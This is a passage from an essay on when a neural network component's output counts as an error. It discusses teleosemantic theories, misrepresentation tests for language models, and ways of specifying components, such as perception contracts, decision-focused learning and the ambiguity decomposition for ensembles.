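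Rabiza's evidence does not close that gap. In one case study, researchers at OpenAI worked out how groups of neurons in an image classifier detect curves, set the weights of a blank network by hand to do the same, and found that the hand-made detectors closely resembled the trained ones. This is good evidence that trained parts have stable roles that people can discover and copy. But a faithful copy of the estimator would also be 3 too high, and we could not tell from the copy's success whether that was a mistake.

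### What past selection favoured

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its job. Selected-effects theories explain the difference by history. The usual view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, is that a thing's function is what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. On this view, pumping is the heart's function because it helped ancestral animals survive. According to *The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics*, the great majority of philosophers who base the content of mental states on biological functions, including Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea, hold that these functions depend on history.

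Coelho Mollo and Millière explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) why history seems necessary. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke can't misrepresent fire. Neurons in an early visual area of the brain also carry information about edges, but they misrepresent the scene if they fire when there is no edge, because evolution selected them for detecting edges. The estimator's number carries complete information about the temperature, since 23 occurs only at 20 degrees. Considered only as information, 23 is no worse than 20 would be. We need to know what some past process favoured before we can call it wrong.

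The same final weights can therefore count as error compensation or division of labour, depending on how they were trained. In one history, an engineer first trained the estimator alone, with a loss that compared its output with the temperature. She stopped too early, when the output was still 3 too high. She then froze the estimator and trained the reader to make the final answer right. The first stage favoured outputs closer to the temperature, so the estimator has the job of outputting the temperature and fails at it. The second stage favoured subtracting 3 because this removed the estimator's error, so the reader is clearly compensating for that error.

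In another history, the engineer trained both components jointly from the start. No step compared the estimator's output with the temperature, so the estimator never got the job it had in the first history.

This dependence on the past leads to a familiar objection. Swampman is an imaginary exact copy of a person that forms by chance. Nothing selected its parts, so a theory based on history implies that its thoughts have no content. A contributor to the online discussion *Teleosemantics & Swampman* argues that it may be useful to treat Swampman's thoughts as if a past process had optimised them to match the world, but that anyone who settles for this has given up the theory. Similarly, someone could type our network's final weights into a file by hand. The copy would behave identically in every test, but on a selected-effects account its estimator would inherit neither of the two histories.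 A defender can accept this and reply that a claim about why a part is there should depend on how it got there. An investigator who has only the weights may still be unable to apply the theory.

### Whether gradient descent selects

So far, we have treated training as a substitute for natural selection. Goldstein and Levinstein defend this in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) on the grounds that weight configurations that reduce prediction error tend to persist, as do traits that improve fitness. They call training a form of artificial selection and hold that the function of a weight configuration depends on its role in minimising the loss.

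Natural selection works on a population whose members reproduce at different rates, whereas gradient descent, the usual method of lowering a loss step by step, adjusts a single network that has no offspring. Philosophers already disagree about a similar case, the structures that form in a brain as an animal learns, and Roloff describes the dispute in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. Millikan reserves direct functions for things that reproduce, so in her view learned structures have only derived functions. Justin Garson objects that her theory first excludes such structures and then readmits them at a lower rank. He and David Papineau also find derived functions a problematic explanation of what learned structures do. Both sides accept that learned structures can have jobs, but they disagree about where the jobs come from.

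Shea avoids the difficulty by appealing to a broader class of stabilising processes, in which he includes both natural selection and learning. Networks also form a literal population, and Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that less successful models quickly become obsolete. But developers presumably choose models for their answers, so this kind of selection would neither favour nor remove an offset that never reaches the answer.

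Whatever we call the process, we can work out which properties of our network it responds to. Let the estimator output T + a, where T is the temperature, and let the reader subtract b. The network's answer is T + a − b, so the loss is

L = ½ (a − b)².

As with the two outputs that had to sum to 47, the derivatives are equal in size and zero for every pair that matches. Training therefore brings a and b to 3 if they start at 6 and 0, and doesn't change them if they both start at 3.

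Training that starts from 6 and 0 does produce an offset, but this doesn't show that training gave the reader the job of repairing the estimator's mistake. One can attribute the surplus in the answer either to the estimator adding too much or to the reader subtracting too little, and training favoured only a match between the two.

When training starts from 3 and 3, it doesn't select the offset. If a disturbance then moves a to 4, training brings both numbers to 3.5 rather than back to 3, because the loss is the same for any shared value. On a selected-effects account, the estimator then has neither the job of outputting T + 3 nor the job of outputting T, so the offset is neither a success nor a failure.

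A defender of the account can reply that training still gave the estimator the job of raising its output by one for every degree. If the output stopped following the temperature, the loss would increase and training would correct it. This is a good reply, but the job it describes doesn't include outputting the correct temperature. An estimator that outputs 23 on a 20-degree day and 33 on a 30-degree day does this job perfectly.

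The result would change if the engineer added a penalty on the size of a and b. Training would then shrink both towards zero, and an offset of 3 at the end would be one that training had not finished removing. Even so, a trait that selection disfavours need not be failing at any job, just as a harmless mole is not a failed organ.

These examples raise the question of whether training selects only the whole network or also its components. Biologists have long argued about whether natural selection operates on genes, organisms or groups, and *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* applies that debate to language models. If training selects only the whole network, its components have jobs only through what they do for the whole. If training also selects components, it selects each one alongside the others. Either way, joint training does not favour an estimator that would be accurate by itself.

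*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts a further objection from Jerry Fodor. A frog's visual system helped its ancestors catch flies. If every fly is a small, dark flying thing and every small, dark flying thing is a fly, natural selection can't distinguish the function of detecting flies from that of detecting small, dark flying things. In the same way, "output the temperature plus 3" and "output whatever number the reader will turn into the temperature" describe the same behaviour throughout our network's training. They require different outputs only when someone replaces the reader. If the temperature is 20 and the new reader subtracts nothing, an estimator that outputs 23 still does the first job but fails at the second.

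A language model's loss may also measure something other than what the investigator cares about. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next word. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) argues that it is hard to find a world-directed function in this task. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that later training may supply one by rewarding answers that agree with the facts. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a common form of this training, in which a second model rates answers in place of human reviewers and its ratings serve as the reward.

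Successive stages of this kind can create an offset between components. Imagine that most of the training texts come from a town whose public thermometer reads 3 degrees too high, so people there write "23" on 20-degree days. A component that outputs 23 on those days helps the model predict their words, so pre-training selects for it. A later stage then rewards answers that match the official weather records. This could make a later component subtract 3 and leave the first one unchanged. The first component's output is then the wrong temperature but still right by the standard of pre-training, and the later stage never gave it the job of reporting the temperature, because that stage rewarded only the final answer.

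### What the reader needs

Fodor's objection suggests looking at what happens to a signal after a component sends it. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and monkeys that hear them run into trees, look up or look down, respectively. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau explains the case in Millikan's terms, with a "producer" that gives the call and a "consumer" that responds to it. A call's meaning depends on the consumer. The call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive, so the call that sends them up trees means that there is a leopard.

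In our network, the estimator is the producer and the reader is the consumer. When the estimator sends a signal s, the reader outputs s − 3, which is right exactly when the temperature is s − 3 degrees. On a consumer-based account, s therefore means that the temperature is s − 3 degrees. At temperature T the estimator sends T + 3, which means that the temperature is T, so its signal is true every day. On a 20-degree day it sends 23, which correctly represents 20 degrees in a code offset by 3. If it sent 20 that day, the signal would mean that the temperature was 17 degrees.

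The estimator can still make mistakes. If it sends 25 at 20 degrees, the signal means 22 and is false. The reader can also fail. Suppose it breaks and subtracts 5, so the network answers 18 when the estimator sends 23. If meaning depended on whatever the reader does, 23 would now mean 18, and the estimator would be wrong without having changed. To avoid this, meaning has to depend on what the reader does when it works properly, which requires the reader to have a job too. Millikan derives this job from selection. Here it can come from the final loss, which plainly favoured readers whose answers matched the temperature.

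The philosopher Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that theories of this type explain what a signal means inside a system that already uses its states as guides, and take that organised use for granted. Wu's concern is how such use first arises. Our difficulty is more modest. The account can tell us what the estimator's signal means only after we have found something that uses it and decided what counts as success for that user.

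A signal may also have several users. The wall display treats the estimator's 23 as 23 degrees, which is wrong, while the reader subtracts 3 and gets the true temperature of 20. The offset is a shared code only among the components that subtract 3, so it would be misleading to call the estimator's output correct without saying for which components. In a transformer, many later components can read what an earlier one adds to the residual stream, and an investigator can't assume that they all follow the same convention.

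Neander looks at the producer instead. Egan writes in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that Neander grounds the standards for judging mental states at least partly in the proper functions of the systems that have them. If joint training gave the estimator the job of sending 23 in response to 20 degrees, the estimator is not at fault on this approach either. The two approaches may disagree when the surroundings cause the error. Suppose sunlight heats the sensor to 25 degrees on a 20-degree day. The estimator sends 28, and the network answers 25. On a consumer-based account, the signal is false. Harding notes that followers of Neander usually deny that such cases are misrepresentations, because the producer did exactly what it was selected to do with its input. An engineer deciding what to repair might prefer their answer, since it points to the sensor.

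Researchers have begun to apply consumer-based accounts to actual networks. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory examines an algorithm that assigns a list of numbers to each word. He argues that these lists describe the contexts in which words appear. If he is right, giving "hot" and "cold" similar lists is accurate when people use the two words in similar sentences, even though it may look like a mistake to someone who expects the lists to describe temperatures.

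The account can miss hidden defects. If a component has a single reader that works properly, and the reader's response is the final answer, the component's signal is true exactly when the answer is right. An error that the reader always removes therefore doesn't count as an error in the signal. This is reasonable for a constant offset, because the reader relies on the signal to find the temperature. It is less reasonable if the estimator outputs 19, 23 or 31 at random on 20-degree days and the reader gets the right answer from a second sensor. The reader then succeeds whatever the estimator sends, so its success doesn't require the temperature to be anything in particular, and the signal has no meaning that could be false. To call the estimator broken, we'd need another account of its job.

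### Testing for misrepresentation

These accounts give investigators no procedure. Harding tries to supply one for language models by proposing three criteria for saying that a model's internal activity represents a property of its input. The activity must carry information about the property, the model must use this information for its task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding assumes that the task has a score for how good each output is, and divides the model into an upstream part that produces the activity and a downstream part that reads it.

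Each criterion has a test:

- Information: a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read the property off the activity, must succeed on inputs it has not seen.
- Use: the investigator changes the activity so that probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give roughly the same readings as before. The model uses the information if its output then gets worse in the expected way.
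- Misrepresentation: the investigator changes the activity so that the probes' readings move towards the truth, again leaving other properties alone. The activity misrepresented the property if the output then improves in the expected way.

The second test is necessary because a model may carry information without using it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond would not represent it. The phrase "in the expected way" is meant to exclude accidental damage. When a model has to choose between "is" and "are", erasing the information about number is expected to make the two equally likely, not to make the model switch to "was" and "were".

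Harding illustrates the third test with BERT, a language model from 2018. Suppose BERT rates the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its internal activity represents "waltzes" as a verb. She edits that activity until the probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the original activity had misrepresented the word.

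Our estimator meets the first two criteria. A probe trained on its outputs and the true temperatures learns to subtract 3, so it decodes 23 as 20. If the investigator blurs the signal, the network's answers get worse. Under the third criterion, there is nothing to correct, because the probe's reading is already true. Someone who ignored the probe and "corrected" the 23 to 20 would make the network answer 17. If the estimator sent 25 instead, moving the signal to 23 would improve the answer, so the 25 would count as a misrepresentation. These verdicts agree with the consumer-based account.

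Harding recommends looking for misrepresentation among a model's failures, where correcting it should help. An error that another component fully compensates for causes no failure, and correcting it can't improve the output, so a test that scores only the final answer won't detect it. But Harding makes representation relative to a task. If the task is to drive the wall display and the investigator scores what appears there, replacing 23 with 20 improves the result, so the same signal is a misrepresentation.

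The test can also miss constant errors. Suppose the reader passes the estimator's number on unchanged, so the network answers 23 on every 20-degree day. A probe trained on true temperatures still learns to subtract 3 and reads 20, so the test finds nothing to correct, although replacing 23 with 20 would fix the answer. Harding requires probes to be plausible stand-ins for the way the downstream part reads the activity, but leaves open which probes qualify. That question matters because a probe that learns a constant offset can hide it.

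In *Use and usability* (2026), misrepresentation similarly depends on an assumption about either the task or the format in which information counts as usable. A decoder that may add a constant can recover every temperature from the estimator's output, but one that may only multiply can't, because no single factor turns both 13 into 10 and 23 into 20. Whether the estimator misrepresents the temperature therefore depends on which decoders the investigator allows.

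In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues for dropping the third criterion. Yetman proposes four conditions as jointly sufficient for representation: an internal state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman leaves out misrepresentation because Yetman rejects the idea behind Harding's criterion, that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure.

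Yetman's main example is a map of Toronto. A driver who holds it the right way round will find her way, while one who lines up its compass rose backwards will get lost just as reliably. A map that shows only the highways correctly will still serve a driver who never leaves them. An accurate representation can therefore lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success, depending on how someone uses it. Yetman also objects to tying representation to one task, since having a map of Toronto should help explain journeys between any two points in the city.

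The argument shows that a network's failure does not by itself mean that the component that sent the signal is at fault. If the reader added 3 instead of subtracting it, the network would answer 26, and the estimator's signal would be as informative as before. But Yetman still describes the second map as incorrect. Dropping the criterion lets an investigator call something a representation without showing that it could be wrong, but it doesn't give her a standard for saying that it is wrong. Maps have such a standard only because there are streets to compare them with and conventions for drawing them. The estimator's 23 easily meets Yetman's conditions, but that doesn't settle whether it is an error.

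The highway map also shows a weakness in Harding's approach. Correcting the side streets would not improve highway driving, so under Harding's test they don't count as misrepresentation, but anyone who later needs them would disagree. Harding's approach suits an investigator who knows exactly what the network is for. Yetman's approach takes into account that a part may come to serve other purposes, but it leaves the investigator unable to judge whether the part misrepresents anything.

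Wu keeps misrepresentation as a mark of the richer kind of representation that theories of mind try to explain, but adds that the system's own organisation must recognise the failure. An observer's judgement that something doesn't match is not enough. The reader's subtraction doesn't meet this requirement, because it treats accurate and inaccurate signals alike. A better candidate would be a reader that compared each signal with a second sensor's reading and replaced the signal only when the two differed by more than expected. An investigator can test whether a correction depends on detecting a discrepancy. If it does, she has a reason to suspect repair that a fixed subtraction wouldn't give her.

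### What an investigator has to find out

An investigator who relies on designers' intentions needs evidence of what they meant the component itself to output, preferably from before anyone saw the offset. If they had no such intentions, she needs to know what people use the system for and how the component contributes to that use. To use a causal-role account, she has to choose a capacity and explain how the parts produce it. She also needs a standard to judge whether the component is in error, because the account doesn't supply one.

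The selected-effects account requires the most information about how the network was trained. The investigator has to know which losses the developers used at each stage, which components they froze, and whether the offset ever affected any of those losses. The final weights don't contain this history. For our network, the starting values of a and b would show how the offset arose, but the 23 would be an error only if an earlier stage had scored the estimator directly.

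A consumer-based account requires us to know what reads the component's signal, what each reader does with it when working properly, and what counts as success for each. Someone who has only the network can find much of this by experiment but may miss a reader outside it, such as the display. Harding's tests also require a task with a score, suitable probes, and edits that change one property without disturbing others. Yetman's conditions require similar evidence about information and use, and a separate standard of accuracy.

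For a jointly trained network whose only output is the final answer, none of these accounts makes the constant surplus of 3 an error by itself. Anyone who calls it an error should be able to point to a further fact, such as a design that specifies degrees, an earlier loss that scored the estimator alone, or a display that shows the estimator's number unchanged. If no such fact exists, the engineer who wants to reuse the estimator can create one by stating what she needs it to output. Her requirement doesn't make the original network defective, but it gives the estimator a job in her new system, and she can check whether it does that job on the first 20-degree day.

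## Writing a specification for a component that can be tested

A testable specification defines what to compare the output with, on which inputs, and how large a difference counts as failure. An engineer can't yet test the estimator against "Output the outdoor temperature in degrees". She still has to decide whether 20.1 on a 20-degree day is a failure, whether the requirement covers days of −30 degrees, and whether one bad reading in a thousand matters. Engineers choose the comparison in several ways, and the same component can pass under one and fail under another.

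### Comparing the output with the truth

The obvious test is to compare the component's output with the ground truth, which is the true value of the quantity the component should report. The engineer collects inputs for which she knows the ground truth and checks that the component's average error on them stays below a limit. This average error is a local loss, meaning a score for one component's output taken alone.

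This test is useful because it doesn't involve the rest of the system. The engineer can run it before the other parts exist, and the result still holds after someone has replaced them all. A failure shows that the fault is in the component, and new parts that nobody has thought of yet can use the output of a component that passes.

But the test needs a ground truth, and it has to be the right one. A good thermometer provides one for a temperature estimator, but a hidden layer whose output has no agreed meaning has none. If the engineer picks the wrong ground truth, she records errors where there are none, as when separate scoring compared the 40 and the 7 with 47. Plain accuracy also ignores the consequences of an error. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, point out that it penalises a self-driving car's detector as much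 for missing a distant parked car as for missing one that brakes hard just ahead.

### Working backwards from the system's goal

An engineer can instead ask which outputs of the component would let the whole system meet its goal. Suppose a thermostat switches a heater on when its sensor reads below 22 degrees, and the sensor reads the true temperature plus a constant e. The heater then comes on when the true temperature is below 22 − e. If the people in the room need that switching point to lie between 19 and 21 degrees, the requirement on the sensor is

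19 ≤ 22 − e ≤ 21, or 1 ≤ e ≤ 3.

A sensor that reads 2 degrees too high passes because it makes the heater switch at 20, while an accurate sensor fails because it makes the heater switch at 22. A local loss would reverse these results, since the squared error is 4 for the first sensor and 0 for the second.

The permitted range for e depends only on the threshold and the room temperatures the people want. For a threshold of θ degrees, it runs from θ − 21 to θ − 19, so a sensor that passes in one thermostat may fail in another. If someone moves a sensor that reads 2 degrees high to a thermostat with a threshold of 20, the heater stays off until the room has cooled to 18 degrees. If she connects it to a display, a 20-degree room appears to be at 22. The sensor met its original requirement, but that requirement did not include measuring the temperature accurately.

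The requirement is even looser if e may vary. The heater has to be on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and it can be either in between. A device that reads 10 in every room below 20 degrees and 30 in every warmer room would therefore pass, although nobody could use it as a thermometer. This kind of specification starts from what the reader needs, as a consumer-based account of content does, but it also gives a condition that an engineer can check.

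Software engineers have a general method for such conditions, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, apply it to systems with a neural network inside. They divide the system into the conventional parts, M₁, and the network with its camera, M₂. The expression ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that whenever M belongs to a system that satisfies the assumption A, that system also has the property P. The basic rule is

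if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩,

where "true" stands for no assumption and ∥ for running the two together. In the thermostat, M₁ is the switch, the heater and the room, M₂ is the sensor, and P is an acceptable switching point. If A is 1 ≤ e ≤ 3, the engineer has to show that every sensor satisfying A gives an acceptable switching point, and separately that her sensor satisfies A.

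A narrower assumption, such as 1.9 ≤ e ≤ 2.1, would also make the rule work, but it would exclude some harmless sensors. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute the weakest assumption, which a component satisfies if and only if the whole system has the property with that component in place.

Their example is an experimental system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the line and its angle to it, and a controller steers accordingly. The plane must stay within 8 metres and 35 degrees of the line. In the simplest version, they divided each quantity into three ranges, giving nine possible estimates, and traced backwards from the unsafe states to the estimates that could lead there. When the plane is between 2.7 and 8 metres to one side and points roughly along the taxiway, six of the nine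 estimates are acceptable. One of these puts the plane on the opposite side of the line and turned by more than 11 degrees. That estimate is acceptable because the controller responds by going straight, which is safe for the moment.

Before computing anything, Păsăreanu and colleagues check that the system would be safe with perfect perception. The thermostat fails this check, because an accurate sensor makes it switch at 22. An engineer following their procedure would then lower the threshold rather than write a specification that requires the sensor to be wrong. This policy is sensible for a new design, but for an existing system it amounts to deciding which part to blame, since keeping the threshold and requiring the offset would satisfy the inequality equally well.

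The method's weak point is showing that a real network satisfies the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof infeasible for TaxiNet because nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. They propose using the assumption for testing and to monitor the network's estimates while the plane moves. In their probabilistic model, the chance that the network breaks the monitor's rule at least once approaches 1 as the run gets longer, for both a more accurate and a less accurate version of the network. However, the monitor's rule is stricter than the full assumption because the monitor has no access to the plane's true position.

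A weakest assumption takes no account of how the actual component behaves, as *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) notes. A perception contract does. It assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted outputs, and it has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the component's actual output lies in M(x).
- Correctness: whichever output in M(x) the controller receives, its action keeps the system within a chosen set of safe states.

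According to *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), such contracts assume a bound on the component's accuracy sufficient to verify the whole control loop. The permitted outputs don't have to centre on the true value. If the thermostat's sensor drifts between 1.5 and 2.5 degrees too high, M(T) can be the range from T + 1.5 to T + 2.5. The sensor then meets this specification, and every reading in the range leads to an acceptable switching point.

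In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) used the idea to repair a system as well as check it. They simulated a car that had to keep its lane and its distance from the car in front, in 54 scenarios that combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. When the controllers received the true distances, the car was safe in all 54. With learned detectors, it hit the car in front or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with bad weather and in none of the others.

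They then trained another network to work backwards from the detectors' output to a set of states that could have produced it, and made the controller act on the riskiest state in that set. This made 33 of the 45 scenarios safe, and the car took on average only 2.8% longer to finish them than with perfect perception. In the other 12, the true state sometimes lay outside the set, so conformance failed and the guarantee no longer held. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The added network is a compensating component by design, and we can confirm that it corrects an error by comparing the detectors' output with the true distances.

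### Scoring an output by what it costs

A component can only pass or fail a requirement of this kind. An engineer ranking two imperfect detectors needs to know how much harm each one's errors do, and she can score an output by its effect on later parts of the system.

Philion and colleagues do this with a planner, the part of a self-driving car that chooses where to go. They run it once on the objects actually present and once on the objects the detector reports. Each run gives a probability for every position the car might occupy over the next few seconds, and the score is the total Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A falsely detected pedestrian on a distant pavement hardly changes the plan, so it adds little to the score. In one scene, a false detection directly ahead changed the plan to a stop, which raised the score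 a great deal. On 75 scenes where the new score and a standard one differed on which errors were more dangerous, people agreed with the new score 79% of the time, although Philion and colleagues were not sure that everyone had understood the task.

This score is defined to be zero for perfect perception, so it would favour the accurate sensor in the thermostat. With that sensor, the heater comes on when the room is at 21.5 degrees. The score counts this as correct because it is what the controller does when given the true temperature. A score would favour the sensor that reads 2 degrees too high only if it measured the outcome, such as how long the room spends outside the acceptable range.

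It is also uncertain how well planner-based scores predict driving. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 detectors into the same simulated car and compared several scores with how well it drove. Average precision, the usual accuracy score, had a correlation of 0.81 with driving performance, and a variant designed for driving had 0.85. Two scores based on how far the planned path moved had 0.78 and 0.70. With 16 detectors, the difference between 0.81 and 0.78 could easily be chance, but the gap was wider for correlation with the number of collisions, at 0.90 against 0.77. Schreier and colleagues used only one planner and did not test Philion and colleagues' own score. Their result is still a good reason not to assume that including a planner makes a score more relevant.

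A planner-based score also depends on the planner used, so *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) advises comparing such scores only when they come from the same one. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, avoid this dependence by using simple physics to calculate how hard the car would have to brake. For a phantom object they add up the unnecessary loss of speed, and for a missed object they take the hardest braking it would require. One phantom lasted 19 seconds and accounted for 7.2 metres per second of lost speed. On two collections of recorded driving, between 65% and 93% of detection errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. They recommend using the scores to find serious failures, not to replace testing the whole car.

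Researchers in operations research go further and train on the downstream cost. Suppose a driver can take a road that always takes 10 minutes or another that will take 12 today. A forecast of 9 minutes for the second road is only 3 minutes out, but it sends her the slower way and costs her 2 minutes. A forecast of 30 minutes is 18 minutes out and costs her nothing. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, defines the decision loss as

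c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c),

where c stands for the true costs, ĉ for the predicted costs, and w* for the best choice given the costs in brackets. It is the true cost of acting on the prediction, minus the cost of the best possible choice. Training a prediction model to reduce this loss is called decision-focused learning.

The method works best when the model is too simple to capture the true relationship. Such a model has to be wrong somewhere, and the decision loss moves its errors to where they don't harm decisions. When the model could capture the relationship, Liu explains, ordinary training can learn it more efficiently, because the decision loss discards much of the information in the data. Training with the decision loss is also difficult because a small change in a forecast usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere (*PolyStepOR*, 2026). *Prediction Loss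 Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2025) makes training more stable by also using the ordinary prediction loss, whose influence fades over time.

A forecaster trained in this way can acquire the same kind of offset as the thermostat's sensor. If it doubles both travel times, to 20 and 24 minutes, the driver still takes the right road and the decision loss is zero, but an app that relied on those predictions would give passengers the wrong arrival time. *DFF* (2025) warns that such a forecaster's predictions tend to be biased when data are scarce, and can lose their physical meaning. How much accuracy is lost depends on the problem. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) accepts a bias towards decision quality as a basic limitation of the approach, but finds that its own method keeps predictions accurate where good decisions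 depend closely on them.

### Learning a local score that agrees with the system's

Running everything downstream to score each output can be slow and expensive. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, therefore train a separate scorer to predict which outputs of a component will help the system. Their method is for systems assembled from several language models, search tools and other programs. Each component k gets a local reward r, which scores its output y given its input x. Let R be the score of the system's final output. The local reward is aligned with R if, for every input and any two candidate outputs y⁺ and y⁻,

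r(x, y⁺) ≥ r(x, y⁻) implies E[R | y⁺] ≥ E[R | y⁻].

If one output of a component has a local score at least as high as another's, it must also lead to a final result at least as good, on average over what the later components might do with it. To train the scorer, Optimas runs the system up to the component and draws two candidate outputs. It then runs the later components several times on each and marks the output with the better average result as the better one. The scorer learns from many such pairs to rank the better output higher.

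A component's score is aligned only with the system as it stands. In a room at 21.5 degrees, an aligned score for the thermostat's sensor ranks a reading of 23.5 above one of 21.5, because only the higher reading keeps the heater off. If someone lowers the threshold to 20, both readings keep it off and the score should rate them equally. In a room at 18.5 degrees, a reading of 20.5 would now leave the heater off when it should be on, so a score that had learned to favour readings 2 degrees too high would be wrong. Optimas updates its scorers with a small batch of new comparisons whenever a component changes. It keeps a change only if the whole system does better on a small validation set.

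Wu and colleagues tested the method on five systems, for product recommendation, medical questions, biomedical search, questions that need several documents, and programming, and it had the best result on all five. They report an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best alternative, though using the highest competing score in each of their columns gives about 10.6%. The learned scorers put the better of two outputs first 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% on the medical questions to 91% on programming. A language model asked to judge the same outputs was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. None of the learned scorers meets the definition, which requires the right order for every pair, so the check on the whole system is necessary.

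Such a score measures how well a component serves its particular system. In the system that answered questions from several documents, the scorer learned to give short answers higher scores, because the final score compared the words in each answer with those in a brief reference answer. The optimised prompt then included an instruction to be brief. This suited the system, but a person who wanted an explanation would consider the component worse than before.

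### A classifier trained to complement people

*Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) trains a component to suit its partner, in this case a person. A model looks at a case and either answers alone or consults an expert, which incurs a penalty. The usual procedure is to train the model for accuracy and then work out when it should ask. The paper instead trains the model and the decision to ask together, on the team's result. During this training, the team's answer is a weighted average, with weight q on the answer after consultation and 1 − q on the model's own. When q is close to 1, a mistake in the model's own answer hardly affects the loss, so training does little to correct it.

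One of their tasks was to detect breast cancer in images of lymph nodes. They had 127 slides that pathologists had labelled under time pressure, and a more careful expert diagnosis served as the ground truth. Over 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the slides. On that group, the separately trained model had an error rate of 0.29, and the jointly trained model made no errors. In another group, where the pathologists were almost perfect, the jointly trained model did worse than the separately trained one. Overall, the team's loss fell by 2%.

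These numbers are small, since a tenth of 127 slides is about 13. A larger experiment on classifying galaxies showed the same pattern. For one type of galaxy, the jointly trained model made more errors than the separately trained one when each worked alone, and fewer when each could consult a person.

Judged against the ground truth, the cancer model has become worse on the slides that people find easy, where the pathologists compensate for its errors. A requirement derived from the team's goal would allow those errors, because the model can output anything on a slide where it consults a pathologist and adopts a correct answer. But deriving that requirement would first take a limit on the team's errors, which Wilder and colleagues didn't set. The joint model is 2% better when scored by downstream cost. They didn't train a local score, but an aligned one would give the model's own answer almost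 no weight on the easy slides and a lot of weight on the hard ones. So the arrangement is a division of labour if a hospital keeps its pathologists, but the model has a hidden defect if the hospital plans to run it alone.

### Choosing a specification

An engineer should first find out what else reads the output. If a display, a second team or a future product might use it, the specification should compare the output with the true value, since other kinds of specification cover only the readers that someone included when writing them. The specified output can still differ from the true value by a known amount. For example, a sensor can pass or fail "the true temperature plus 2, within half a degree" on its own, and any reader that knows the specification can subtract the 2. If the output has only one reader, a requirement derived from what that reader needs is often better, because it doesn't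 reject components for harmless errors.

She should also ask which parts will change. If the thermostat's threshold moves, she can quickly recalculate the permitted range for e. She would have to rerun a planner-based score with the new planner, and make new comparisons for a learned local score. The people who work with a model can change too, and a classifier trained around one group of pathologists may not suit the next.

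Ground truth may exist for the system's final answer but not for the component, in which case the engineer has to work from the system's result. If the system must never cross some limit, she can derive a requirement for the component from that limit, provided she can model the other parts. If the harm comes in degrees, she can measure how much the component's errors worsen the final result. A learned score is useful when running the whole system for every comparison is impractical. None of these methods will reveal an error that another part always removes, so an investigator who suspects such an error still needs some ground truth for the component itself.

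Writing two specifications and checking whether any component can meet both is often worthwhile. With the threshold at 22, no sensor can be accurate to within half a degree and also make this thermostat switch between 19 and 21. With the threshold at 20, the switching requirement allows an error e from −1 to 1, so an accurate sensor meets both specifications.

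## Measuring offsets between parts whose outputs are added or averaged

Once an investigator has chosen the components and a specification for each, they can measure how much of one component's output another cancels. The simplest case is an ensemble, in which several complete networks, called members, receive the same input and the system averages their predictions. No member takes another's output as input, and all have the same reference specification, that the prediction should equal the target. The investigator therefore needs only the predictions and the targets.

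### The ambiguity decomposition

Let f₁, …, f_M be the members' predictions for one input, f̄ their average and y the target. Each member's error is the sum of two gaps, one between the member and the average and one between the average and the target:

f_j − y = (f_j − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Squaring both sides gives

(f_j − y)² = (f_j − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)² + 2(f_j − f̄)(f̄ − y).

Now take the mean over the members. In the last term, f̄ − y is the same for every member, and the gaps f_j − f̄ have a mean of zero because f̄ is the members' average. The last term therefore vanishes, and rearranging the rest gives

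(f̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (f_j − y)² − (1/M) Σ (f_j − f̄)².

The ensemble's error equals the mean error of its members minus the spread of their outputs around the mean output. This result is known as the ambiguity decomposition because Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1994, called the spread "ambiguity".

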